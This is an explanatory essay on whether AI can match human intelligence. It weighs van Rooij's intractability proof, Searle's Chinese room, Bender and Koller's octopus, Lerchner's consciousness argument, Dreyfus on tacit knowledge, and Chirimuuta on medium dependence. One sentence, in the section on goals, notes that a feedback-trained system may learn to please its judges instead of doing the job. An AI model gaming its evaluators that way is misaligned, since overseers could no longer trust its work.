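Suppose a host has three rules for a party. Ann or Bob must come, Ann won't come without Carol, and Bob and Carol can't both come. If Ann comes, Carol must come and Bob must stay away, which satisfies all three rules. Each rule involves only two people, so deciding whether one of them comes either satisfies the rule or settles whether the other comes. A computer can handle thousands of such rules in a moment. If rules can involve up to three people ("Ann, Bob or Carol must come"), a decision about one person often leaves two possibilities open, the possibilities multiply, and the general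 problem is NP-hard. That general problem still includes easy cases, such as those where every rule involves only two people.

The proof doesn't determine whether learning human behaviour is one of the easy cases of learning from examples or one of the hard ones. It also doesn't give the "lower bound" on the real difficulty that van Rooij and colleagues wanted, because although they made Dr Ingenia's problem easier than the real one in several ways, they also made it harder by requiring a method that works on every source of data.

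The same gap affects their argument that engineers can't build a mind piece by piece. Their reasoning is that quickly learning each ability separately and quickly joining the results would amount to a fast method for learning the whole, which the theorem rules out. This argument works only if the theorem is about human behaviour.

### Could the proof be repaired?

Guerzhoy thinks that somebody might in principle reduce a known hard problem to learning real human behaviour, though this will fail if learning human behaviour isn't hard. He describes three obstacles.

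One objection is that a proof needs a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, and nobody has one. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij stresses that the proof covers only sources that a fast program could generate. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction excludes far too little, since it still allows, for example, sources full of ungrammatical strings that no person would ever write.

Another approach would be to show that some *part* of human behaviour is impossible to learn. People can follow algorithms, including ones that encrypt messages, and nobody can feasibly work out a good cipher from its output. Guerzhoy doubts that this helps. People have little working memory, so they carry out long algorithms with pen and paper, and if the data include the intermediate steps, the algorithm may be easy to learn. If the data leave them out, the problem becomes artificial. His example is a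 one-time pad, which combines a message with a secret random key as long as the message. No machine could learn to predict the result without the key, but neither could another person. To match people, a machine only has to be able to encrypt a message when somebody gives it the method and the key.

The third obstacle is that real learners have built-in preferences, which may happen to suit the problem. The part after next explains this.

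Guerzhoy acknowledges that nobody has shown that human behaviour has a structure that makes it tractable to learn, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable.

Even if the proof were repaired, it might not show a barrier in principle. *A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013) objects that complexity theory is mainly about how the computation a problem requires grows with the problem's size, while human intelligence is finite. One of the 1,000-character messages imagined earlier takes about 4,900 binary digits. If the number of steps needed for learning grew as 2<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is the number of binary digits, a message of that length would require about 10<sup>1475</sup> steps, which no machine could ever perform. But 2<sup>√*n*</sup> also grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, and for the same message it is only 2<sup>70</sup>, or about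 10<sup>21</sup>, fewer operations than the largest AI training runs have already used. The best methods for some NP-hard problems, such as colouring a map with three colours, take a number of steps that grows roughly as 2<sup>√*n*</sup>.

### The claim in 2025 and 2026

In 2024, van Rooij and colleagues concluded from the theorem that any AI system built in the next few decades would be at best a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations and unable to meet even the theorem's low standard.

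A program can be wrong in exponentially many situations and still be right nearly all the time. About 10<sup>30</sup> situations can be described with 100 binary digits, so a program that erred in one out of every million would be wrong in 10<sup>24</sup> of them. The claim about the low standard is harder to defend, because meeting that standard only requires beating chance. A random string of 1,000 characters is almost never a sensible reply to a message, so a chatbot that replied sensibly one time in a hundred would easily beat chance. One could defend the theorem as a claim about much longer situations, but then it wouldn't show that today's systems must fail at the lengths people actually use.

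Other statements of the theorem are more careful. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site about language and literature, reported a talk in which van Rooij described learning a model of human cognition as NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Guerzhoy could accept something close to this, since his complaint is that real engineers do make such assumptions.

The claim became stronger again in a 2025 preprint, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, in which van Rooij and Guest wrote that the Sun will die before anyone creates AGI through machine learning, and that AI systems "cannot possibly approximate human cognition and behavior in any reliable way". The version a journal published in June 2026 kept the remark about the Sun but replaced "possibly" with "realistically" and "reliable" with "reliable domain-general", so the second claim no longer denied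 that a system might imitate people well at a limited task. In Radboud University's announcement of the article, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij said that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition". Both versions of the article cite the 2024 proof as settled, without mentioning Guerzhoy's objection.

An example in another paper from the same group, *Modern Alchemy* (2025), works against the claim. In it, Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij criticise "makeism", which includes the belief that people can remake the mind in a computer. They compare attempts to do so with Europe's long effort to copy Chinese porcelain, which they describe as a search through combinations of ingredients and methods. Thirty possible ingredients give about a billion combinations, before counting the ways to fire the clay. Johann Böttger nevertheless produced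 true porcelain in Saxony in 1708, some four centuries after Chinese potters had perfected it. Guest and her colleagues argue, fairly, that a mind is not a substance like porcelain. But the alchemists succeeded despite the huge number of combinations because they had samples to examine and some idea of which materials were worth trying.

### Why no learner can learn everything

An inductive bias is a learner's built-in preference for some patterns over others. Counting shows why every learner needs one.

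Suppose a task has ten inputs, each yes or no, and the answer is also yes or no. The inputs can be combined in 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, ways. A function assigns an answer to each combination, so there are 2<sup>1024</sup> functions, or about 2 × 10<sup>308</sup>. Suppose a learner has seen the right answer for 1,000 of the combinations. The other 24 could still have any answers, so 2<sup>24</sup>, or nearly 17 million, functions fit the examples. For each unseen combination, exactly half of these functions give the answer yes, so the examples don't help the learner predict the other 24 answers unless it has some reason to prefer certain functions to others.

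This is an instance of the no-free-lunch theorems mentioned earlier. Averaged over all the functions, every learner gets half of the unseen cases right. Brcic and Yampolskiy include these theorems, and similar ones about searching for the best solution, in their survey of impossibility results. The theorems apply to brains too, so no learner of any kind can learn all 2<sup>1024</sup> functions from a sample of their cases.

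A bias changes this. Suppose the learner assumes that the answer depends on only one of the ten inputs, and either copies it or reverses it. That leaves 20 functions, and ten random examples have about a 98 per cent chance of eliminating all but the right one. But the learner can't learn the right function if the assumption is false, for instance if the answer is yes exactly when an odd number of the inputs are yes.

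The convolutional networks described earlier have a built-in bias that suits photographs. Guerzhoy says that for any particular function a computer can compute, some suitable learner exists. A repaired proof would therefore have to deal with the possibility that some bias suits human behaviour. He allows that people may never find such a bias, but says that, as far as he knows, nobody has proved that they won't.

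One can take his point further. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that a program that behaves like people exists. A "learner" that ignores its data and prints that program would immediately solve the problem for human behaviour. Nobody knows how to write this learner, but it exists if the assumption is true, so no theorem could show that *every* learner fails on human behaviour. A repaired proof would instead have to show that nobody could find a suitable learner in a feasible amount of time.

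Children acquire human behaviour from a few years of experience, so if thinking is computation, a suitable learner can acquire it from a feasible amount of data. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that children start with a bias from evolution. But engineers can look for that bias by studying brains, and the theorem doesn't cover that approach because Dr Ingenia receives only situations and behaviours.

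### Is human intelligence general?

In December 2025 two AI researchers disagreed in public about how much people can learn. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. In his view, human intelligence is highly specialised, and our belief that it is general is "simply an illusion". For example, he said, people are bad at chess compared with computers because they don't have the memory to explore enough sequences of moves.

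Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem means any finite system has to specialise to some extent in what it learns. But he argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines. As for chess, he found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented it at all.

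A counting argument supports LeCun. A brain with 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, each storing up to ten bits, can hold at most 10<sup>16</sup> bits. Listing the answers of an arbitrary function of 60 yes-or-no inputs takes 2<sup>60</sup>, or about 10<sup>18</sup>, bits. Nearly all such functions can't be described much more briefly, so a brain can't store them, let alone learn them. The paper LeCun later co-wrote with Goldfeder and colleagues makes the same point, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*.

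Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines also skips a step, because a computer that can run any program can't necessarily discover the right program from examples. In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold proved that no single program can learn every computable function of the whole numbers, however many examples it is given. But Hassabis can defend the ordinary meaning of "general" without claiming that people can learn all of these functions. People learn languages, trades, games and sciences that did not exist when their brains evolved, and that is a remarkable range even if it is a tiny fraction of all functions.

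LeCun and Hassabis were arguing more about a word than about what machines can do. LeCun doubts that language models will reach human level, but he doesn't deny that some machine could. Hassabis said at Davos a month later that today's systems were "nowhere near" human level, according to Fortune (2026). If LeCun is right that human intelligence is specialised, a machine needs biases that suit only the problems people can learn to solve if it is to match that intelligence.

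## Must a machine understand or be conscious to match human performance?

Suppose engineers find a learner whose biases suit human behaviour, and it produces a program that converses as well as anyone. Some philosophers would say the program still understands nothing. Even if they are right, its lack of understanding might never affect what it can do.

### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that programs understand nothing is in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980). Searle was arguing against strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. He did not object to "weak" AI, which treats computers as tools for studying the mind. His example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man storms out of a restaurant without paying because his hamburger is burnt. Such a program could answer that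 the man didn't eat the hamburger, even though the story doesn't say so.

The thought experiment goes as follows.

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him how to match symbols by their shapes and which symbols to pass back.
2. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches background information, a story and questions. They call his output answers and the rules a program.
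3. The rules are so good that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's.
4. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
5. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

Since the rules could be those of any program, Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. A program has rules about the shapes of symbols (syntax) but not what the symbols stand for (semantics).

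According to the "systems reply", the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese. Some defenders say a second system inside his head would understand it. Searle replies that this second system would know only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle", and that insisting otherwise assumes what the defenders have to prove.

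Searle's critics can make the same complaint about him. The man's failure to notice any understanding is evidence only about him, and even he may not be aware of everything that happens in his head. Imagining someone shuffling paper also makes it easy to underestimate how much computation a program does. A language model with 100 billion weights performs about 200 billion multiplications and additions for each word or part of a word it produces. A person doing one a second without sleep would need more than 6,000 years to produce the first word. Few people have reliable intuitions about whether such a process could amount to understanding.

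The "robot reply" puts the computer inside a robot, so that a camera and limbs connect its symbols to real things. Searle imagines himself in the robot's head. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera and others move the limbs, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. He gives a similar answer to people who would simulate a Chinese speaker's brain neuron by neuron. A man could do the same by opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, and neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

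All these versions assume, in step 3, that the answers are as good as a native speaker's. The Chinese room therefore challenges whether a programmed computer understands, without limiting what it can do. Searle says his desk adding machine can calculate without understanding anything, and he doesn't dispute its sums. He also thinks an artefact could have a mind if it duplicated the brain's power to produce one, perhaps with a different chemistry.

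### A machine that looks up every answer

In 1956 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John McCarthy made a related objection to Turing's conversational test. A machine could pass by looking up a stored answer to everything a judge might type, and few people would call that thinking. The table of replies described earlier covered only single messages. A conversation needs a larger table, because a good reply depends on what came before.

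Suppose a judge types five messages of 100 characters each, using 30 symbols. The table needs a separate fifth reply for every possible series of five messages from the judge. It can ignore the machine's own earlier replies, since the table already fixes them. The number of entries for the fifth reply is

(30<sup>100</sup>)<sup>5</sup> = 30<sup>500</sup> ≈ 4 × 10<sup>738</sup>.

Nearly all of these series are gibberish. Shannon estimated that ordinary English carries only about one binary digit of information per character, because so much of it is predictable. That leaves roughly 2<sup>100</sup> sensible messages of this length and 2<sup>500</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>150</sup>, series of five such messages. The observable universe has about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Even if the judge had only 1,000 messages to choose from at each turn, the table would need more entries than there are atoms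 by the 27th message.

The table shows that good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence. But it would be too large for any real machine to hold an open conversation this way. A language model with a trillion weights fits into about two terabytes, so if it converses well on any subject, it must be using regularities in language and in the things people talk about. Using those regularities may or may not count as understanding. A short or undemanding conversation is much weaker evidence, since people in the 1960s became attached to the chatbot ELIZA, which mostly turned their own sentences back into questions.

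### An octopus on the telegraph

Unlike Searle, the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller argue that missing understanding would eventually show in performance. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation

*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*,

a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker can use it to communicate. To understand is to get from *e* to *i*. They claim that a system trained only on form, such as strings of letters, can't learn this relation however much text it sees.

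In their story, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and chat by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns, though it has never seen anything that A and B talk about. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It can make small talk, and when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can still pass as B by replying "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what "bear" or "stick" refers to.

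Bender and Koller tried the bear request on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. One of its suggestions was to strap the sticks to one's chest and run away. They also gave it the words "Three plus five equals" five times, and it continued with seven, six, ten, five and, once, no number. They suggested that such sums were beyond any pure language model. That prediction failed the same year their paper appeared, when OpenAI reported that GPT-3, also trained only to predict text, correctly answered every two-digit addition in its test after seeing some examples.

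Another of their tests was to train a model on Java programs alone and ask it what a program would output. In 2024 Alex Gu and colleagues set a similar task with 800 short Python functions. GPT-4 gave the right output for 81 per cent of them when it worked through the steps. Today's chatbots also tend to give sensible advice about bears, but that is weaker evidence, because their training data includes plenty of safety advice and probably the octopus paper. A fair version of the catapult request would need a device that nobody had written about.

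Many current models have also learned from pictures and from people's ratings of their answers, so they are no longer trained on form alone. Bender and Koller accept that data of this kind could let a system learn meaning. They also accept that Java code can contain such data, since programmers often include tests that state what a function should return for a given input. But ordinary text also contains a lot of similar material, such as worked sums and recipes with descriptions of how the dish turned out. If this material counts as more than form, their argument applies to hardly any real language model.

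Other critics doubt that the form of language carries as little meaning as the story suggests. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that people use language to store facts and experiences, so learning from it is learning about the world. Guerzhoy (2024) presents a lecture challenging the argument in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*. The title suggests one possible objection, that an octopus looking for the simplest explanation of the messages might reasonably infer a world with islands, ropes and falling coconuts.

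A machine may even be able to connect words with things afterwards. If you have a list of the distances between thirty towns with unfamiliar names, and a map with thirty unlabelled dots, usually only one way of matching the names to the dots will fit all the distances. Neural networks represent words and pictures as long lists of numbers, and similar things get similar lists. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), one can map the lists for words onto those for pictures accurately enough to find the right visual concept from text. This counts against Bender and Koller only if researchers can find the mapping without labelled pictures, since labels would supply the link that the octopus lacks.

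Some formal results also support Bender and Koller. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) studies a learner that can check whether two expressions have the same value. The learner can work out which expressions are equivalent if each expression always means the same thing, but the task can become uncomputable if meaning varies with context. However, this result is about whole classes of possible languages, and people do understand the particular languages they use.

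Part of the dispute is about the word "meaning". *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that a text-only model's representations are meaningless if meaning is only reference to things in the world, but may have meaning if meaning also includes what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called sense, roughly the way an expression presents its object. Choosing between these definitions doesn't change how well the model answers. The octopus argument is at most a claim about one method, training on text alone.

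### Does a program need a goal?

The philosopher Tim Crane made a more general argument against AGI in a January 2026 debate with his colleague Simon Rippon at the Central European University. Kurier's *Kann KI denken?* reports that Crane considers AGI impossible in principle. He argued that a computer program always needs a defined goal, but that general intelligence has none because it can't be reduced to a single task, so there can be no program for it.

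Rippon replied that engineers no longer have to program every step, because they can train a system by giving it feedback. They don't need an exact definition of intelligence as long as they can recognise intelligent behaviour.

Crane's conclusion also doesn't follow from his premises. Even if every program needs a goal when it runs, the programmer doesn't have to choose that goal in advance. A satnav has no destination until a driver enters one. A general program could likewise take a goal and a situation as inputs and produce an action. Training does need an exact target, such as a low error in predicting text, but that target doesn't have to define intelligence. Natural selection produced intelligent animals without any definition of intelligence.

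Feedback has limits. If people can't tell a good answer from a bad one, they can't reward the good one, and a system may learn to please its judges instead of doing the job. Teachers have similar trouble with pupils, but the pupils still learn.

### Simulating a mind

Crane also warned against judging thought by behaviour alone. Alexander Lerchner, a scientist at Google DeepMind, gives a detailed version of that warning for consciousness in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026). He argues that a computer can simulate consciousness but can't have it merely by running a program.

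His argument starts from what it takes for a machine to compute something. A chip passes from one physical state, *p*, to another, *p*′. To call this a computation, someone has to apply a mapping *f* that gives the states a meaning:

*f*(*p*) = *A* and *f*(*p*′) = *A*′.

For example, *p* might be a voltage and *A* the number 1. With different mappings, the same series of voltages could represent a melody, the melody backwards or share prices. Lerchner concludes that a computation exists only for a "mapmaker", a conscious being who assigns the meanings, and so computation can't be what produces consciousness. He compares a simulated mind to simulated photosynthesis, which makes no sugar.

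Academics cited by the Greek news site Infocom welcome the paper but say that its arguments are decades old and that it neglects earlier work. Another objection, from the blog Commons Wire (2026), is that symbols aren't simply a product of experience, because a word can change the experience it describes. That is true of people who already have experiences, but it doesn't explain how symbols could create a first one. *Computation Enables Action*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it is absurd to call machine consciousness impossible because there is nothing magical about brains. Lerchner agrees in part, since he allows that an artificial system with the right physical make-up might be conscious.

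A more serious difficulty is that we could also interpret the voltages in a brain in many ways, yet brains are conscious. So being free to choose a mapping can't show that a computer has no experience. Lerchner would reply that a brain's experience comes from its physical make-up, however we interpret its voltages. But then we need to know which physical processes produce experience, and his argument was supposed to work without a full theory of that. Philosophers have reached no consensus. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that relatively few of them hold theories that rule out conscious AI completely.

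None of this limits what a computer can do. Lerchner expects that highly capable AGI would be a sophisticated tool without feelings, although 404 Media's *Google DeepMind Paper Argues LLMs Will Never Be Conscious* suggests that his paper conflicts with AI executives' talk of AGI. On his account, a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, regardless of what the symbols mean or whether anything feels pain. If voltages alone determine what the machine does, a lack of conscious experience can't make it perform worse.

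### What would show that a task requires consciousness?

Some things, such as enjoying a concert or sincerely complaining of toothache, require consciousness by definition, so a machine that feels nothing can't do them. Sitting with a dying patient is a less obvious case. A machine might do and say everything a good nurse would, yet the patient may want someone who really cares. That is a requirement about who does the work, like a customer's insistence on a handmade chair that nobody could tell from a factory copy.

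For other tasks, evidence on whether consciousness is necessary would have to begin with studies of people. Rippon pointed out in the debate that much of human intelligence is unconscious. In a condition called blindsight, people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their field of view, but they can often guess where a light is in that region far better than chance. They seldom use this information unless someone asks them to guess. This suggests that conscious sight helps people act on their own initiative, but the damage might simply have destroyed both conscious sight and the ability to use visual information unprompted. The evidence also concerns only human brains, and a machine may not need everything a person needs to do the same task.

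To show that no machine could do a task without consciousness, researchers would need a way to detect consciousness that didn't depend on the task. Otherwise, if a machine succeeded, they could declare it conscious. They would also need a reason why nothing other than consciousness could make that performance possible.

It is hard to find a reason why a machine would have to be conscious to match human performance. If experience doesn't affect what neurons do, it doesn't affect behaviour, so no task depends on it. If it does, a machine could produce the same effects in another way, unless something about them is impossible to compute or build. The argument from consciousness then depends on a physical barrier of the kind discussed earlier, such as the uncomputable process Penrose proposed.

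Evidence for such a barrier could come from emulating a human brain. Suppose an emulation matched the original at everything people do unconsciously but kept failing at tasks they do only when conscious, however much detail researchers added. Suppose also that recordings from living brains showed neurons behaving differently from the model during exactly those tasks, in a way that no computable rule could reproduce. That would be strong evidence that ordinary computers lack something the tasks require. Nobody can run this test yet, because no emulation comes close to a human brain.

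## Does human ability depend on a living body?

Some critics of AGI argue that machines cannot match every human ability without a living body. They make three claims that need separate answers: that human skill rests on knowledge nobody can write down, that only living things can set their own goals, and that a brain's abilities depend on the living cells it is made of.

### Skills that nobody can put into words

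Tacit knowledge means knowing how to do something without being able to state the rules one follows. Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who made the term known, gave the example of cycling. To stay up while leaning at an angle θ and moving at speed *v*, a cyclist has to steer along a curve of radius

*r* = *v*<sup>2</sup> / (*g* tan θ),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 18 km/h and a lean of five degrees, that is about 29 metres. At half the speed it is about 7 metres. Hardly any cyclist knows this formula, and learning it would not help a beginner to stay on.

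The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began using this kind of observation against AI in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. The programs of the time applied explicit rules to lists of facts, and Dreyfus denied that experts work this way. A learner driver may change gear at the speeds an instructor named, but an experienced driver changes when it feels right, and Dreyfus saw no reason to think that the experienced driver was following hidden rules. Landgrebe and Smith's parrot, which solves an unfamiliar problem at once, has the same sort of practical intelligence.

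The largest test of the rule-based approach was Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat started in the 1980s to type common sense into a computer, one fact at a time. Topper (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Possible?*, picks out Dreyfus's best argument against it. The more facts such a system holds, the longer it takes to find the relevant ones, whereas people usually recall things about a subject more easily the more they know about it. Lenat tried to fix this by adding facts about how to search. After 40 years, Cyc had 25 million entries but still lacked an adult's common sense.

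The computer scientist Peter Denning draws a broader conclusion in his book *Turing's Mistake* (2026). According to his publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, he lists five areas of tacit knowledge that "elude machine learning":

- common sense
- everyday dealings with other people and our surroundings
- feelings and perceptions
- skills of performance
- social and historical culture

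Denning's "representation problem" is that a computer can work only on what somebody has encoded in a physical form it can process, and tacit knowledge is hard to encode. A virtuoso violinist, for example, can't tell a pupil how to produce beautiful music.

Violin pupils learn by listening, copying, and moving a finger when a note sounds out of tune. They acquire the teacher's skill without a description of it, so the lack of a description can't be what keeps the skill from a machine. A machine does need examples and results in encoded form, such as the sound of the note or the path of the bow, and microphones and cameras provide those. In 1998 the physicists Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had a program learn to balance a simulated bicycle. They gave it no rule for steering. The program tried movements, received a penalty when the bicycle fell, and ended up with a table of numbers that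 let it keep the bicycle upright.

Denning seems to accept part of this reply. He expects neural networks to develop tacit knowledge that people cannot understand. If so, a machine can hold knowledge that nobody has put into words, and the remaining question is whether it can hold enough of the right kind. His claim that a robot can't grasp how a musician feels is about consciousness. Even if he is right, this would limit the robot's playing only if something audible in the music depended on the feeling.

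He also says that we have no idea what to measure in the body to reveal tacit knowledge. That may be true, but a gap in our knowledge is not a barrier in principle. Learning to cycle physically changes a person, mainly in the brain, so the skill has a physical form even if nobody knows how to measure it.

### What survives of Dreyfus's criticism?

Dreyfus's objection about searching applies to databases like Cyc but hardly at all to neural networks. A basic language model does about the same number of multiplications for each word whether it learned a thousand facts or a billion in training, because the number depends on the network's size. His objection that experts don't follow explicit rules also loses its force, since programmers don't write a network's skills as rules.

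Dreyfus's criticism of neural networks has held up better. When they came back into fashion, he pointed out that a network will generalise from examples as people do only if it shares their sense of what is similar and what matters. He thought people get this sense from having a human body, through their physical needs, the ways they move and their fear of injury. A robot learning to clear a table has to recognise that a half-full glass needs different handling from an empty one, which people learn partly by spilling drinks on themselves.

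Lenat answered the claim about bodies with the case of a woman described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth and unable to use her hands for most of her life, but she had learned a great deal from books that others read to her. Dreyfus replied that she still had feelings, and a body with an inside and an outside that people could move around in the world. This is a fair reply, but it requires very little of a body. If being wheeled through a room is enough, it is hard to see why a robot on wheels would not qualify. Topper complains that Dreyfus denies that even an AI inside a robot is truly embodied, without making clear what is missing.

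The need for a human sense of what matters is harder to dismiss. Training on human-made text and video can supply some of it, since people mostly write about and film what matters to them. How much it supplies has to be tested, and the robot trials below give some evidence.

### Can anyone list the uses of a screwdriver?

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue that organisms can do something no algorithm can. Their argument is about affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that things present to someone with a goal. For example, a step lets a person climb, and a locked door keeps them out.

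1. An object's uses depend on who has it, what they want and what else is to hand. A screwdriver can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. Nobody can list all its uses in advance.
2. One use doesn't follow logically from another. An engine block can serve as a paperweight, and one can crack a coconut on its corner, but no amount of reasoning about paperweights leads to coconuts.
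3. An algorithm can only draw conclusions from the categories and properties that its designers built in, openly or by implication.
4. So an algorithm can't discover a really new use.
5. Organisms do this all the time. Some of what they do is therefore not computable, and AGI is impossible for any machine equivalent to a Turing machine.

Steps 1 and 2 are plausible, but a machine doesn't need a list of uses. People don't have one either, and someone who has never thought of an engine block as a nutcracker can still notice that it is heavy and has a hard corner. The use follows from these properties and a little physics, though not from any other use. Roli and colleagues agree that a program could reach the answer this way, but they say the use would then have been in its premises all along. By that standard, a person who works out the use from knowing that hard corners break shells hasn't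 discovered anything either.

A finite set of built-in elements can also cover uses that nobody foresaw. For example, suppose a robot arm has seven joints and can send each one to any of 100 positions, ten times a second. It has 100<sup>7</sup>, or 10<sup>14</sup>, possible commands at each moment and 10<sup>1400</sup> possible sequences in ten seconds. Anything the arm could do with a screwdriver in ten seconds is one of these sequences, to within the precision of its joints, even though its designers never listed them.

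Roli and colleagues reply to this sort of point by comparing a program's world to a box of Lego bricks, which fit together in a vast but fixed number of ways. The real world, they say, also contains sticky tape and a cutter, which let us join and reshape the bricks as we like. This is a problem for a program whose only concept is the brick, but a camera records a brick cut in half as easily as a whole one.

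The paper's strongest point is that the real difficulty lies in finding a good sequence among 10<sup>1400</sup>. A robot that has to open a coconut and bumps into an engine block at random gets no sign that it is closer to its goal, or that "hard and sharp" will matter and "moved to the left" won't. If several steps have to be combined, nothing rewards the early ones. This makes blind search hopeless. People avoid blind search by imagining what would happen, and a robot with a good enough model of how things break could do the same. The argument therefore becomes one about resources, and it has the same weakness as the others of that kind, because a suitable bias can make an otherwise impossible search easy.

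### Whose goals?

The other half of the argument is that only living things want anything. An organism dies if it stops building and repairing itself, so some things are good or bad for it. Roli and colleagues say that nothing matters to an algorithm, which is why it can't tell what is relevant. Jaeger (2023) again contrasts living agents with algorithmic ones in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. In a July 2026 interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, he still treats the ability to judge which problems are worth solving as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI.

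A forum reply, *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, disputes the paper's statement that an algorithm's actions never arise from its own internal history. A language model's weights record its training and its working text records the conversation so far, so the reply treats "internal history" as just another term for memory. This leaves open whether a machine can have wants of its own, but one can respond by asking which tasks require them. Most jobs come with a goal that someone else has set. People also choose goals for themselves, but they do so under drives they didn't choose, since nobody decides to find hunger unpleasant. A designer who gives a machine broad aims and lets it work out the rest puts it in a similar position.

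Roli and colleagues consider the objection that people might be unable to tell a sophisticated algorithm from a true agent by its behaviour, and admit that their argument might then have no practical importance. They answer that their account explains more about living things, such as how they repair themselves. That may be so, but the answer gives no example of a task at which the algorithm would fail. They also limit their conclusion to algorithms and leave open the possibility that engineers could build a general intelligence out of living cells.

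Tests of current models nevertheless give the paper some support. In *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models problems that call for an unusual use of an everyday object, such as opening a sealed box with the tip of a key. The models often picked a plausible object, but their scores fell by more than 60 per cent when they also had to name the right part and the property that makes it work. Increasing model size soon stopped improving scores, and telling a model to reason step by step helped little. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) adds that models that can process images may suggest a use without checking that the object is rigid or sharp enough for it.

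These are weaknesses of particular models, and the scores may understate what those models can do. Qian and colleagues built their tasks from a database of about 150,000 uses, compiled with the help of a language model. If nobody can list every use of an object, the database can't contain every good answer, and a model could lose marks for an idea that would have worked.

### Does thinking need living cells?

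A process is medium independent if it can run on different materials without any difference that matters. Morse code is an example because only the lengths of the signals matter, so the signals can be flashes of a lamp, sounds from a buzzer or marks in a notebook. Ordinary computation is medium independent too. If thinking is computation, it seems to follow that silicon can think as well as neurons can.

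In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, published in *Philosophy of AI*, Chirimuuta (2026) objects that this ignores the resources required. She calls a system *practically* medium independent if some formal description of it accounts for everything the system is known to do and can feasibly be run on a fundamentally different material. She thinks the brain fails this test because a description that included its chemistry would take too many resources to run, and a simpler one would leave out too much.

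Her main reason comes from evolution. Suppose you signal to a friend across a valley with your arm. If only "up" and "down" count, each position carries one binary digit, or bit. If your friend can tell 32 angles apart, each position carries log<sub>2</sub> 32 = 5 bits for much the same effort. But the second code depends on the arm's ability to hold many angles, so it is harder to transfer to a lamp that is only on or off. Chirimuuta argues that brains need so much energy that they evolved to use every such opportunity. Most signalling in the brain uses local chemical reactions, which take little energy. Electrical spikes take more, and they carry the messages that have to travel far or arrive at a precise time. A system that relies so heavily on the properties of its material is hard to transfer to a different one.

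This is a good argument that a faithful digital copy of a brain would use more energy than a brain, but a weaker argument that the copy would need every chemical detail. Evolution may have made signals out of whatever molecules were available, but a model might need only the signals' effects. The fruit fly model described earlier predicted simple behaviour well without most of the chemistry. Chirimuuta herself cites a simplified model of visual cortex that did surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one, and she leaves open how much detail is needed.

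Her conclusion is also limited to "human-like AGI", by which she means a machine that has the whole set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, because it approximates the brain's own way of working. She doesn't rule out that neural networks have, or will have, an "alien" form of intelligence. A machine with that form of intelligence would still be AGI in this report's sense if it did the work as well as people do.

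Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, makes a similar case in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium. He points out that all computers are equivalent only if one ignores time and memory. In real time, he says, only an equivalent material can produce equivalent thinking, so very human-like thought needs something like human tissue. He adds that making such tissue would cost more than having a baby.

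Kelly is right about the theory of computation, but his conclusion doesn't follow. A modern laptop has quite different chips from a 1980s console, but it can run the console's games at full speed because it is fast enough to handle the extra computation needed to imitate the console's chips. Whether a computer can do the same for a brain depends on how much extra computation that would take. Kelly also expects machines to think in ways unlike ours and regards this as their main advantage.

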